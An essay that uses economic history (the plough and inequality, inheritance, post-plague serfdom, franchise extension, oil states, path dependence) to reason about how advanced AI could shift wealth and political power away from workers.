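Here L is human labour and x is the work of oxen, measured as the human labour it replaces. T is land and m is manure, measured as the extra land it is worth. φ is the importance of land in production. If φ is 0.5, the first fraction equals 1. A household with hoes might use 10 units of labour on 2 units of land, with manure worth another 2, which gives a ratio of 2.5. If it adds oxen that do the work of 50 units of labour, it might farm 10 units of land without manure, and the ratio rises to 6. The ratio rises because the household has six times as much labour, counting the oxen, but only five times as much land and no manure to add to it.

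Bowles and Fochesato call an economy "labour-limited" if labour is the scarce input and "land-limited" if land or another material asset is. Among communities without states, the average Gini was 0.355 at 90 labour-limited sites and 0.577 at 16 land-limited ones. The land-limited sample is small, and its earliest sites depended on copper or salt, not ploughed fields. *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) supports the general pattern with a much larger sample. It compared house sizes at 1,176 sites around the world and found an average Gini of 0.239 at labour-limited sites and 0.394 at land-limited ones, though the two groups overlapped considerably. The Americas had no ploughing animals, but land still became the scarce input where people built large terraces, drains and irrigation works. The scarcity of land or other assets therefore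 seems to matter more than the plough itself.

The plough's early date is a problem for any account that relies heavily on the plough to explain permanent inequality. Allen (2025), in *The Third Check*, dates its invention to probably around 6500 BCE, at least 3,000 years before the first cities. Bogaard and colleagues also find that cattle were already pulling loads or ploughs when farming spread through western Asia and Europe, and that the effect on farming depended on social and political conditions. Specialised ox teams working large fields may have come later, in which case part of Bowles and Fochesato's account could still be right. But if farmers had ploughs for thousands of years before inequality became permanent, something else must have changed too.

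### How inheritance multiplies inequality

Luck alone makes some families richer than others in every generation, through good harvests, theft or disease. Whether the differences build up depends on how much of them children inherit. Bowles and Fochesato describe this with an equation in which wealth is measured in logarithms, so that equal steps stand for equal percentage changes:

child's wealth = β × parent's wealth + (1 − β) × average wealth + shock

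The number β measures how strongly wealth passes from parent to child. At 0, having a rich parent gives a child no advantage. At 0.5, if one parent is 10 per cent wealthier than another, the first parent's child can be expected to be about 5 per cent wealthier than the second's.

To find the long-run level of inequality, take the variance of both sides. Average wealth is the same for everyone, so it adds no variance. The shocks are unrelated to parents' wealth, so the other two variances simply add up:

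variance among children = β² × variance among parents + variance of shocks

In the long run inequality settles at a level where both generations have the same variance, V. Then V = β²V + variance of shocks, and therefore

V = variance of shocks / (1 − β²)

Across a set of recent small-scale societies, the average β for material wealth is 0.476. The long-run variance is 1/(1 − β²) times the variance that a single generation's shocks would produce, or about 1.29 times at this average. If β were 0.8, the multiplier would be about 2.78. The multiplier grows without limit as β approaches 1, and at 1 or above inequality keeps growing.

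In societies that farm with hoes, β averages 0.089 and the multiplier is barely above 1. In those that use ploughs or keep herds, β averages 0.605 and the multiplier is about 1.58. Bowles and Fochesato assume a similar difference in ancient societies. On that assumption, stronger inheritance accounts for about 35 per cent of the rise in inequality between labour-limited and land-limited communities, larger shocks for 52 per cent, and the combination of the two for the rest. The share for shocks is the least certain because nobody can observe ancient shocks, so they infer them from the inequality that inheritance does not explain.

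Technology affects β, since parents can leave their children a field but not their physical strength. Inheritance rules also affect it. In more than two-thirds of 83 hoe-farming societies in a standard anthropological sample, children do not by convention inherit from their parents, and property often returns to a wider kin group. A society that adopted the plough but kept such a rule would have had a lower β than one that let each family keep its land.

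### Why states and slavery also mattered

Before there were states, large fortunes tended not to last. At Ban Non Wat in Thailand, an elite grew rich by controlling the trade in bronze and other exotic goods. Its wealth lasted about eight generations and then declined sharply, probably because bronze had become easier to get. Owners also had to worry about their neighbours, who were armed and could leave or burn down an owner's house.

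Bowles and Fochesato suggest that the inequality caused by the plough might have faded too if political power had not become more concentrated. The first governments in Mesopotamia were what they call proto-states, whose rulers relied on kinship and personal ties and had no monopoly of force. Even so, proto-states made attacks on the property of the rich less likely to succeed. The average Gini for communities under proto-states was 0.706. It was higher in the Roman Empire, which had a stronger state and used enslaved people for much of its work.

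Slavery turned labour into property. Roman law allowed owners to buy enslaved people outright and leave them to heirs, which no one could do with a free worker's labour. In an example from Bowles and Fochesato, one large owner has ten units of land and 19 enslaved workers, and ten free households have one unit of land each. Counting only land, the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.78. It rises to 0.87 if each enslaved person is worth as much to the owner as a unit of land.

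The data cannot separate the effect of states from that of farming methods, because every proto-state in the sample also had land-limited farming. But inequality rose at some sites before any proto-state appeared, so states did not create the first large fortunes, though they may have made them permanent.

Allen gives property an even larger role. He argues that if villagers had kept their land in common, better farming would only have led to more villagers, until everyone was as poor as before. Private landowners limited the number of people on their estates to get the highest rent, and they spent the rent on craftsmen, soldiers and priests, who formed the first cities. Taxes could have much the same effect. This result comes from a theoretical model and depends on the assumption that population always grows until ordinary people are at subsistence. But if it is even roughly right, the same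 plough could have led either to a crowded countryside of equally poor villagers or to a city with a rich upper class, depending on who controlled the land.

The plough made land worth accumulating, and political power then helped determine who could keep it. There is some direct evidence that politics affected inequality. Bogaard and colleagues compared land-limited sites and found that those under collective government were less unequal than those under more autocratic government in western Asia, South Asia, Europe and South America, though not in Mesoamerica or North America. This is hard to reconcile with strict determinism but compatible with the second premise, which requires only that production helped to reshape institutions.

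### How far AI resembles the plough

Like the plough, advanced AI would make assets more valuable relative to human labour. In the formula for the value of land, machines would add to x just as oxen did. But oxen could not bring in the harvest, so landowners with large fields still needed people. Advanced AI would leave few tasks that still needed people, and no employer would pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that did the same job. If that cost were below what a person needs to live on, most people could not support themselves on wages.

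AI may affect wealth more as slavery did than as the plough did. A company with robots would own its labour force and could add to it without limit, and its shareholders could pass their stakes on to their heirs. Unlike a Roman landowner, the company would not have to feed a workforce or force anyone to work.

Predicting which assets would become valuable is harder. Farmers could breed more oxen but not make more land within walking distance of the village, so the gains from the plough went to whoever held the land. If robots can build robots, competition may push the price of machines down towards the cost of their energy and materials. The owners of land, mines and power plants might then hold the largest fortunes, while those of AI companies might shrink as the bronze traders' wealth did. If a few companies could keep the best AI systems to themselves, they would hold the largest fortunes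 instead.

Inheritance would probably matter more than it does now, because people with poor parents could no longer save from their wages. If this raised β from 0.476 to 0.8 while shocks stayed the same, the long-run variance of wealth would more than double, and about three-quarters of the increase would happen within three generations. These figures are illustrative. A tax on inheritance or a grant of assets to every citizen would lower β again.

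The long delay between the start of farming and lasting inequality is a poor guide to how quickly AI could have a similar effect. Early farmers had no courts, land registers or police to protect a large fortune, and their neighbours could stop anyone from building one. AI companies already have legal owners, and states enforce the owners' claims, so ownership could become more concentrated without new institutions. States can also tax those owners or buy their shares, which no authority at Çatalhöyük could have done.

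## Why labour scarcity freed some peasants and bound others

The Black Death made people scarce relative to land, the opposite of the plough's effect. It reached Sicily in October 1347 and crossed Europe within about five years. Because it killed people but left fields, livestock and buildings intact, it is close to a natural experiment in how institutions respond when workers suddenly become scarce. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England, while landlords in Bohemia and much of eastern Europe were tightening it.

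A serf held land from a lord, owed the lord payments and unpaid work in return, and could not leave without permission. In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, serfs needed the lord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and their children inherited their status (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021, *Was Domar Right?*). Unlike most slaves, serfs had their own farms and households, but the lord had first claim on much of their time.

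### Two outcomes of the same plague

Estimates of the Black Death's toll range from 30 to 60 per cent of Europe's population. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports average mortality of about 40 per cent across 274 places. Mortality was around 55 per cent in England and 50 per cent in Italy, but between 20 and 35 per cent in the Low Countries, central Europe and Portugal. Within Italy, about 60 per cent of Florentines died, while Milan had relatively few deaths.

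English lords first tried to keep their old terms. The Statute of Labourers limited wages, but each lord with empty fields had a reason to break it and hire at the market rate. About half of the English population, some 2 million people, were serfs in 1300. By 1400 the number had fallen to about 1 million, or 35 per cent of the population, and by 1500 to a few thousand. Jedwab and colleagues summarise a study of 28 manors in which the historian Mark Bailey found that serfdom declined mainly because peasants left farms with bad terms, and less because of revolts or formal grants of freedom.

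In Bohemia, lords were already demanding forced labour by 1350. Between 1450 and 1500 the crown and parliament passed laws that let lords demand more of it and restrict peasants' migration. After 1550 many lords set up breweries, ironworks and fish farms, which gave them more uses for unpaid workers. Historians call this expansion of lords' powers in eastern Europe the second serfdom. Bohemian peasants owed forced labour until 1848, and Russia kept serfdom until 1861.

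The contrast is less neat because of these dates. Much of the tightening of serfdom in eastern Europe came a century or more after the Black Death, with wars and a growing grain trade in between, so the plague can't have been the only cause of the second serfdom. Nobody has been able to estimate how many people the plague killed there, either. But labour was scarce in both regions for long periods, and any theory that links scarcity to freedom or to coercion has to explain why the outcomes differed.

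### Wages, coercion and class

The historian Michael Postan argued that labour scarcity freed peasants. Before the plague, a growing population competed for land, so lords could impose harsh terms. Afterwards, peasants could move to vacant farms and workshops, and a lord who insisted on the old dues risked losing his tenants. The economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas extended this argument to all of western Europe. Its weakness is that it seems to imply that scarcity should have freed peasants in eastern Europe too.

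In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar reached nearly the opposite conclusion by starting from the lord's income. Where land is plentiful and workers can move, landowners bid against each other for labour until wages take almost everything an extra worker produces. Land then earns its owner little unless the workers cannot leave. Where people are plentiful, competition for work keeps wages near subsistence anyway, so a lord gains little from serfdom. Domar's theory fits thinly populated Russia, but not England, which was crowded and half enserfed in 1300 and became freer when labour grew scarce. Domar added the condition that the government must side with the landowners, but he did not try to explain when it would.

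The historian Robert Brenner disputed both positions in 1976. He argued that if labour was scarce in both east and west, scarcity could not explain why they diverged, so the cause had to be the relative strength of lords and peasants. The state was an important part of that strength. Each lord benefited when others refused to take in runaway serfs, but could also gain by quietly taking in a few himself. Klein and colleagues describe how the Bohemian state addressed this problem by making lords return each other's serfs. Jedwab and colleagues report another theory, that kings who relied on nobles for soldiers had to let them have serfdom, while kings who could pay an army out of taxes did not.

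Brenner was right that labour scarcity alone could not decide the outcome, but it might still have created pressure towards both freedom and bondage, with local conditions determining which was stronger.

### A model with two opposing effects

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which both Postan and Domar can be right. It works as follows:

1. A lord meets a worker and decides how much force to prepare, *g*. This can mean armed guards, but also friendly courts or the confiscation of identity papers.
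2. The lord offers a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
3. A worker who refuses suffers harm *g*, escapes, and receives an outside option worth *u*, such as a wage in a town.
4. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level, *a*, which is also the probability of success. A success produces *x* units of output, which the lord sells at price *P*.

The contract has to leave the worker no worse off than running away, which is worth *u* − *g*. Each extra unit of force therefore lets the lord pay one unit less after a success. The lord's expected profit is

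profit = a × [Px − u + g − e(a)] − C(g)

where *e(a)* is the extra pay needed to induce effort *a*, and *C(g)* is the cost of force.

Force and effort are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A unit of force lets the lord cut the wage by one unit, but he pays the wage only when the work succeeds. If the probability of success, *a*, is 0.5, that unit of force saves him 0.5 units on average, and if *a* is 0.8, it saves him 0.8. Harder work raises *a*, so a lord who wants harder work has more reason to use force.

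Labour scarcity then has two opposing effects on the lord's use of force. In Domar's effect, fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises, the workers' effort becomes more valuable, and the lord uses more force to get it. In Postan's effect, scarcity raises wages in towns and on other farms, which makes effort more expensive to obtain. The lord settles for less effort and pays wages less often, so force saves him less money and he has less reason to use it. Postan's effect is more surprising, since one might expect lords to use more force on workers with somewhere better to go.

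Scarcity increases coercion if its direct effect raises *Px*, the value of a success, by more than it raises *u*. If *u* rises by more, coercion falls.

An example with invented numbers shows both results. Suppose force costs *g*²/100 and *e(a)* is −50 ln(1 − *a*), which rises steeply as success approaches certainty. The best level of force is then 50 × *a*, and the best level of effort depends only on the gap between *Px* and *u*.

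| Situation | Value of a success (Px) | Outside option (u) | Gap | Effort (a) | Coercion (g) | Worker's welfare (u − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 70 | 10 | 60 | 0.50 | 25 | −15 |
| After it, near strong towns | 75 | 30 | 45 | 0.43 | 22 | 8 |
| After it, with weak towns and grain exports | 105 | 15 | 90 | 0.60 | 30 | −15 |

When labour becomes scarce, a worker near strong towns gains 23 units, 20 from a better outside option and 3 from milder coercion. A worker near weak towns gains 5 units from a better outside option but loses 5 to harsher coercion, so scarcity leaves that worker no better off.

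Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the second row and eastern Europe the third. Western buyers wanted eastern grain, which kept its price high, and eastern towns were few and weak. In the second half of the eighteenth century only 3 to 4 per cent of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19 per cent of western Europeans.

This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to construct after the event, because the model can fit either outcome unless someone measures both prices and outside options. Domar's effect can also reverse if lords must pay for guards before they know whether they will have any workers, since scarcity then makes guards a worse investment. The model doesn't settle Brenner's question either. It represents political power as the cost of force, which depends on factors such as whether slavery is legal, and Acemoglu and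 Wolitzky acknowledge that a full account would have to explain how employers get the state to help them.

### Land and forced labour in Bohemia

Comparing places with the same government is one way to look for the effect of scarcity. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie 2017), an earlier version of the Bohemian study, uses a 1757 tax register covering 11,349 villages with known labour dues. The average village had between 13 and 14 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week. If the work of draft animals is converted into human days, the figure rises to 321. About 16 per cent of villages owed no labour, though their inhabitants were still serfs.

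The statistical analysis estimated separately whether a village owed any labour and how much, controlling for village size, access to towns and differences between estates. In the three-quarters of villages with less than about 12 hectares per household, 10 per cent more land per household went with roughly 2 to 3.4 per cent more human labour for the lord. When animal labour was included, the increase was 5 to 10 per cent in most villages. The effect faded where land was most plentiful, probably because families there needed nearly all their labour to feed themselves. Access to towns had no clear effect on human labour dues, which suggests that Bohemian towns offered serfs little escape.

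Heavy dues are unlikely to have made land more plentiful, because serfs could not freely move away to escape them and the rules forbade serfs to divide or combine farms. But villages may have differed in ways the register does not record, such as how much skilled work the lord needed. Klein and colleagues therefore used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of land, and still found more coercion where land was more plentiful.

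These results support Domar's prediction better than they support the two-effect model. One village with spare land could hardly change the price of grain, so the price effect cannot easily explain differences between neighbouring villages. Klein and colleagues stopped basing their analysis on the two-effect model because the data needed to test it across countries do not survive. They instead analyse how a lord chose between forced and hired labour, where scarcity could in theory favour either one.

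### Plague and serfdom in Estonia

The Baltic evidence comes closer to an experiment, because the scarcity there came from sudden deaths. In *Contagious Coercion*, Raster (2023) studied three plagues in what is now Estonia, in 1605–6, 1657 and 1710–12. The last killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population. Landowners kept written contracts listing the labour each serf household owed, and Raster used thousands of them to measure the days of work owed per week for each *haken* of land (about 6 hectares). The average in 1732 was 27.5 days, so a household with a quarter of a *haken* owed about seven days of work a week, which its members could share.

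Some manors lost everyone in 1710–12, while others lost nobody. Within the same county, the characteristics that Raster checked, including population density and distance to roads, did not predict which manors lost the most people. Comparing manors should therefore give a reasonable estimate of the effect of labour scarcity.

Labour dues were higher where the population had fallen further. After the last plague, dues were about 2.2 days per *haken* higher, or 8 per cent of the average, on a manor whose loss was one standard deviation larger. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the population change that the disease caused, the estimated effect rose to about 5.3 days, or 20 per cent, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about ten days. For the two earlier plagues, where the only measure is the change in population, the effects were only 2 to 3 per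 cent of the average.

Estonian serfs had few places to go, since the German elite controlled access to towns and cooperated in returning runaways. Raster reports in the abstract that scarcity had a stronger effect where outside options were weaker, but gives no estimates of this in the results section. The working paper is unfinished, and its tables on wartime recruitment, which might have affected where the plague spread, contain no results. Because all the manors had much the same laws, comparing them can't show what scarcity would have done under a government that protected runaways.

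In Germany, by contrast, research cited by Jedwab and colleagues found that labour coercion was more likely to decline in the areas with the highest mortality from the Black Death. Scarcity thus seems to have increased coercion in Bohemia and Estonia and reduced it in parts of Germany, as one would expect if its effect depends on local conditions. Nobody has yet measured those conditions well enough to confirm that outside options explain the difference.

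### Forecasting from an economic shock

Someone in 1350 who knew only that labour had become scarce could not have predicted whether peasants would become freer. They would also have needed to know where peasants could go, who would buy the lords' grain, and whether rulers would help catch runaways. Similarly, knowing how AI will affect wages would not be enough to predict which rules of ownership and work will follow, and two countries with identical machines could end up with different rules.

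The model is most useful for the period before AI can do nearly everything. Suppose machines had taken most jobs but hospitals still needed human nurses. The nurses' work would be valuable and their alternatives poor, the combination that favoured coercion in eastern Europe. But if millions of displaced workers could retrain as nurses, competition would lower wages without coercion, as in Domar's crowded country. A basic income large enough to live on would improve workers' alternatives in either case, because they could refuse bad terms without finding another employer.

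Postan, Domar, Brenner, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky all assume that lords need workers. But after the Black Death, many English landlords reduced their need for labour by switching from grain to sheep. *Labour Scarcity and Productivity* (Marczinek 2025) finds that northern European regions struck by plague in the 1710s moved into exports that used more capital. Their populations recovered within four decades, but the effects on productivity and trade lasted for almost a century.

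Advanced AI would take this response much further. Once machines cost less than hiring or coercing people, owners would have no reason to do either. This makes a return to serfdom unlikely, at least as a way of obtaining labour. Workers would also lose the bargaining power that English peasants had after the plague, when a lord lost income every time a tenant left.

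## Political power when owners no longer need workers

Workers can bargain over laws as well as wages by threatening to stop work. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European governments gave most men the vote and began to provide schools, pensions and insurance. One explanation is that ruling elites had little choice, because workers could strike, rebel, refuse to fight or stop paying taxes. Several writers on AI infer that elites could take back the vote and welfare if machines did the work, the fighting and the policing, and the machines' owners paid nearly all the taxes. Ordinary people would then have lost most of the leverage that won them these gains.

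Each step of this argument could fail. Elites may have had other reasons for sharing power. Ordinary people may keep some power even if nobody needs their labour. An elite that could withdraw votes and welfare might not want to, or its members might not agree to do it.

### Why elites gave workers the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that rich elites gave the poor majority the vote, even though they expected higher taxes, because no other promise would have prevented a revolution. An elite that offers money during unrest can stop paying once the unrest ends, but extending the vote gives the majority power over future taxes.

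In their model, *y* is a poor person's income before any redistribution, and *G* is the most that taxing the rich could add to it each year. Revolution is possible only in some years, for instance during a slump or after a defeat in war, and *q* is the chance that any given year is one of them. The weight people put on next year compared with this one is β. When revolution is possible, the poor compare three average yearly incomes:

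with the vote = y + G

with only a promise of redistribution = y + G × [1 − β(1 − q)]

after a revolution = R

The elite's promise to redistribute wealth is worth less to the poor than the vote because the elite will keep it only in years when the poor might revolt. The poor's payoff from a revolt, *R*, depends on how much wealth they could seize and how much the fighting would destroy.

Suppose *y* is 40, *G* is 18, *R* is 50 and β is 0.9. The vote is worth 58, more than *R*, so it always prevents a revolution. If danger is rare, with *q* at 0.2, the promise is worth only about 45, less than *R*, and the elite must extend the vote. If *q* is 0.8, the promise is worth about 55, and the elite can pay the poor and keep power. The elite must extend the vote when *q* is below about 0.51.

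The model therefore predicts that a constant threat of revolution makes elites less likely to extend the vote. This may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state before it became a democracy. Adult men could vote there after 1870, but landlords controlled rural voting and parliament could not appoint ministers. Germany became a full democracy in 1919, after military defeat and the threat of revolution. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote earlier.

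British politicians were open about their fears. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first Reform Act, told Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the second act, which in 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

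In this model, the poor have power because they can seize wealth, whether or not they work. Unemployed people could still threaten an elite if enough of them could overcome its police and soldiers. If advanced AI eliminated wages, *y* would fall towards zero, which would make revolution more attractive. But automated police and soldiers could reduce *R* to almost nothing. Automating them may affect political power more than automating production, because an elite that faced no danger in any year would not have to offer votes or money.

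### Revolutions abroad, wars and party rivalry

A few selected countries can fit a theory by coincidence. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the theory that rulers extend the vote when they fear revolution, using 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938. The threat of revolution can't be observed directly, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these alarmed rulers and encouraged their opponents. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king promised to extend the vote to more people after revolutions had spread across central Europe towards Copenhagen.

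Each additional major revolution somewhere in Europe raised the share of men who could vote by about 2 percentage points in the short run, and raised the odds that a country would pass a major suffrage reform that year by 75 per cent. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution. It was smaller in a sample of up to 21 countries that included parts of eastern and southern Europe.

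Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. Aidt and Jensen allowed for this in several ways, including a count of each country's prominent liberal writers, and the result held. When they controlled for everything that affected all countries in the same year, the estimate became slightly smaller and less certain. They also calculated that unmeasured factors would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This is good evidence that fear of revolution was one cause of reform, but it doesn't show that fear was the main cause.

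War is another possible cause of wider voting rights, because governments that conscript millions of men may have to offer them something in return. Being at war was associated with an increase of 3 to 4 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but Aidt and Jensen found no clear effect of war on the timing of reforms.

Party rivalry may also have helped extend the vote. The British Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one a year later, perhaps to win the new voters' gratitude. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this explanation because the act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where they were strong. The party also lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and fought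 over its details. But they accept that rivalry and changing values contributed, and they attribute British women's right to vote mostly to changed attitudes, which is a large exception because women are half the adult population.

If elites shared power because they feared revolution or needed soldiers, automated armies would remove that reason. But parties would still compete as long as elections decided who governed, and a moral belief in equal votes does not depend on whether people's work is needed.

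In Aidt and Jensen's model, elites can also choose repression, and they do so when it costs them less than democracy would. Democracy costs them more where wealth is unequal, because poor voters have more to gain from taxing the rich. In the countries with usable data, revolutions abroad did less to extend the vote where inequality was higher. Advanced AI would probably make repression cheaper and, without redistribution, make wealth more unequal. Both changes would favour repression over reform.

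### Governments that live on oil

No modern country has run without workers, but some governments have gone for decades largely without taxing them. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil. A government that needs taxes has to keep its people productive and fairly cooperative, while one that owns an oilfield can pay its soldiers and buy off its rivals without taxing the public.

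Studies disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But they may have been less democratic before anyone found oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that foreign companies had kept. The reply is reasonable, because oil is thought to help autocrats through the revenue their governments receive, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence.

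The effect of oil on democracy also seems to depend on how democratic a country already was. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays that compares AI with oil, cites research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Autocracies also differ greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the oil money. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, lists Oman among oil states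 where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil provide welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he began to expand public services. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to want their support. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make rulers much less afraid of revolts.

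When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with a capable civil service and little corruption. Its sovereign wealth fund was worth more than 1.7 trillion dollars by 2025, or over 300,000 dollars per person. Drago and Laine attribute this success to good government alone. But by their own figures, oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Much of the rest depends on people who work. Norway therefore shows that an established democracy can manage a windfall well, but not whether democracy survives when the government can do without its workers.

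Even the most oil-dependent state needs some people. In late 1978, striking oil workers stopped most of Iran's exports, which helped bring down the shah. If machines had run the wells and policed the streets, the strike would have been impossible and the protests much less dangerous to him. Evidence from oil states may therefore lead us to underestimate how much power people would lose to advanced AI.

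### How AI could weaken citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to everything that states get from people. Citizens influence a government by voting, but also because it needs their taxes, their work in its offices and their service in its police and army. Officials can use discretion in applying a harsh law, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. If governments replaced these people with AI, perhaps for ordinary reasons such as saving money or keeping up with a rival state, the people could no longer restrain them in this way.

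In this account, people could lose political power without anyone planning to seize it. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws. Politicians might lose control too, because they could no longer follow the decisions made in their name. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly predicts that people will keep the vote but lose real power, because institutions will come to treat human judgement as a source of expensive delay.

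Drago and Laine argue that the leaders of states and large companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or can affect who holds power. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would get no financial return from schools or hospitals. It would also have less reason than an oil state to develop its people's skills, because AI, unlike oil, does not run out. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse". They predict that it will happen by default, but think strong democratic institutions could prevent it.

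Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democracy as an unlikely but catastrophic risk. He builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's account and adds a problem with taxation. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, payroll and purchases. If it used the factory to make robots that grew its food and built its houses, there would be no sales or wages to tax. A state could still tax the land and the factory, but only if it could make the family pay.

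Carvalho also cites some direct evidence that technology can reduce unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests, and that the purchases quelled unrest. People still had to act on what the cameras recorded, so the evidence supports the claim that AI makes repression easier but does not show that a government could do without human police.

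Opposition could begin long before machines replace most workers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as organised resistance. He expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict. The objection is serious because workers who expected to lose their power would have good reason to use it while they still had it.

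Kulveit and colleagues answer a version of this objection by arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making resistance harder. Resistance would also be difficult to organise if jobs disappeared one occupation at a time, because nurses and electricians might feel safe while translators and programmers lost their leverage. Nobody can test these predictions directly until some economy needs far fewer workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is an empirical study connected to the same theory, but it examines how chatbots affect individual users' beliefs and choices, not how governments treat citizens.

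### Support for people who do not work

Rich countries already spend heavily on people whose labour employers do not value, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho (2026) cite this spending in *Controlling the capital after AGI* and argue that it could in principle continue indefinitely. In their explanation, each rich person keeps paying tax because the rest would act against anyone who stopped, so the support does not depend on owners fearing the recipients. If one rich person evades tax, the others' taxes pay for the courts that make him comply.

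Trammell and Ho also explain why this arrangement might be fragile. By the same logic, robot owners could agree to make a yearly gift to everyone else and punish any owner who refused. No one proposes relying on that, because a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it.

Pensions are the largest example of such support, but pensioners have protections that a permanently unemployed population would lack. Most of them once worked and paid for earlier pensioners. Today's workers expect to grow old, and many would have to support their own parents if pensions stopped. In a fully automated economy, new generations would never have worked, and the owners whose taxes funded the payments would not expect to need them.

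Economic growth could make it much cheaper, relative to national income, to support people who lose their wages. Workers receive about 60 per cent of national income in the United States, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If all of that went to owners instead, replacing it would take transfers of the same size. In an economy ten times as large, those transfers would take only 6 per cent of national income. Owners would then gain fairly little by ending the payments, and might keep paying rather than accept even a small risk of revolt. But people who depended on the payments would have no way to insist on more if the price of land or energy rose.

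The vote could give workers political power even when owners no longer need them, if it lasted. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. They defend this as a simplification, since people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. But France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after introducing universal male suffrage, and Italy, Germany, Austria, Spain and Portugal all abandoned democracy between the world wars. These countries' governments still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so being needed was not enough to protect people's right to vote.

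Workers would not automatically lose political power if owners stopped needing them. If elected governments still controlled the police, the army and the machines that worked for them, a majority could tax owners even if owners had no use for its labor, but if a small group controlled those machines, it could ignore an election it disliked. Pensioners, whose labor is also no longer needed, have never had to face such a group alone, because the soldiers, officials and taxpayers on whom governments depend have parents and expect to retire themselves.

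## How economic institutions change, and how fast

Economic institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. In the early 1960s the United States changed its pension rules so that people who retired at 62 could expect about the same total benefits as those who retired at 65. Retirements still clustered at 65 well into the 1990s, as Peyton Young reports in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), apparently because people had come to see it as the normal age to stop work. Rules about ownership have richer defenders than a retirement age does, so they could also persist long after advanced AI changes production.

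### Path dependence and critical junctures

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls an economic outcome path dependent when it depends on earlier outcomes, not only on current conditions. One of his examples is the width of railway track. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways, set his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred a wider track, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width. New lines had to connect with neighbouring ones, and replacement track had to fit the trains a company already owned.

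David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, calls a random process path-dependent if its own history changes the long-run probabilities of its outcomes. Tossing a fair coin is not path-dependent, because the share of heads approaches one half however the first tosses fall. Suppose instead that an urn holds one red and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls also settles, but it could settle at almost any value, and the first few draws strongly influence which.

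The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people rarely stay with a bad outcome if they can foresee a better one and coordinate to reach it. For example, the maker of a better product can sell it below cost until enough people use it, then raise the price. Puffert replies that people often lack the necessary foresight. The objection is also weaker for institutions than for products, since nobody owns a system of land tenure, so nobody could recover the cost of promoting it. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) expects self-reinforcing processes to be common in politics.

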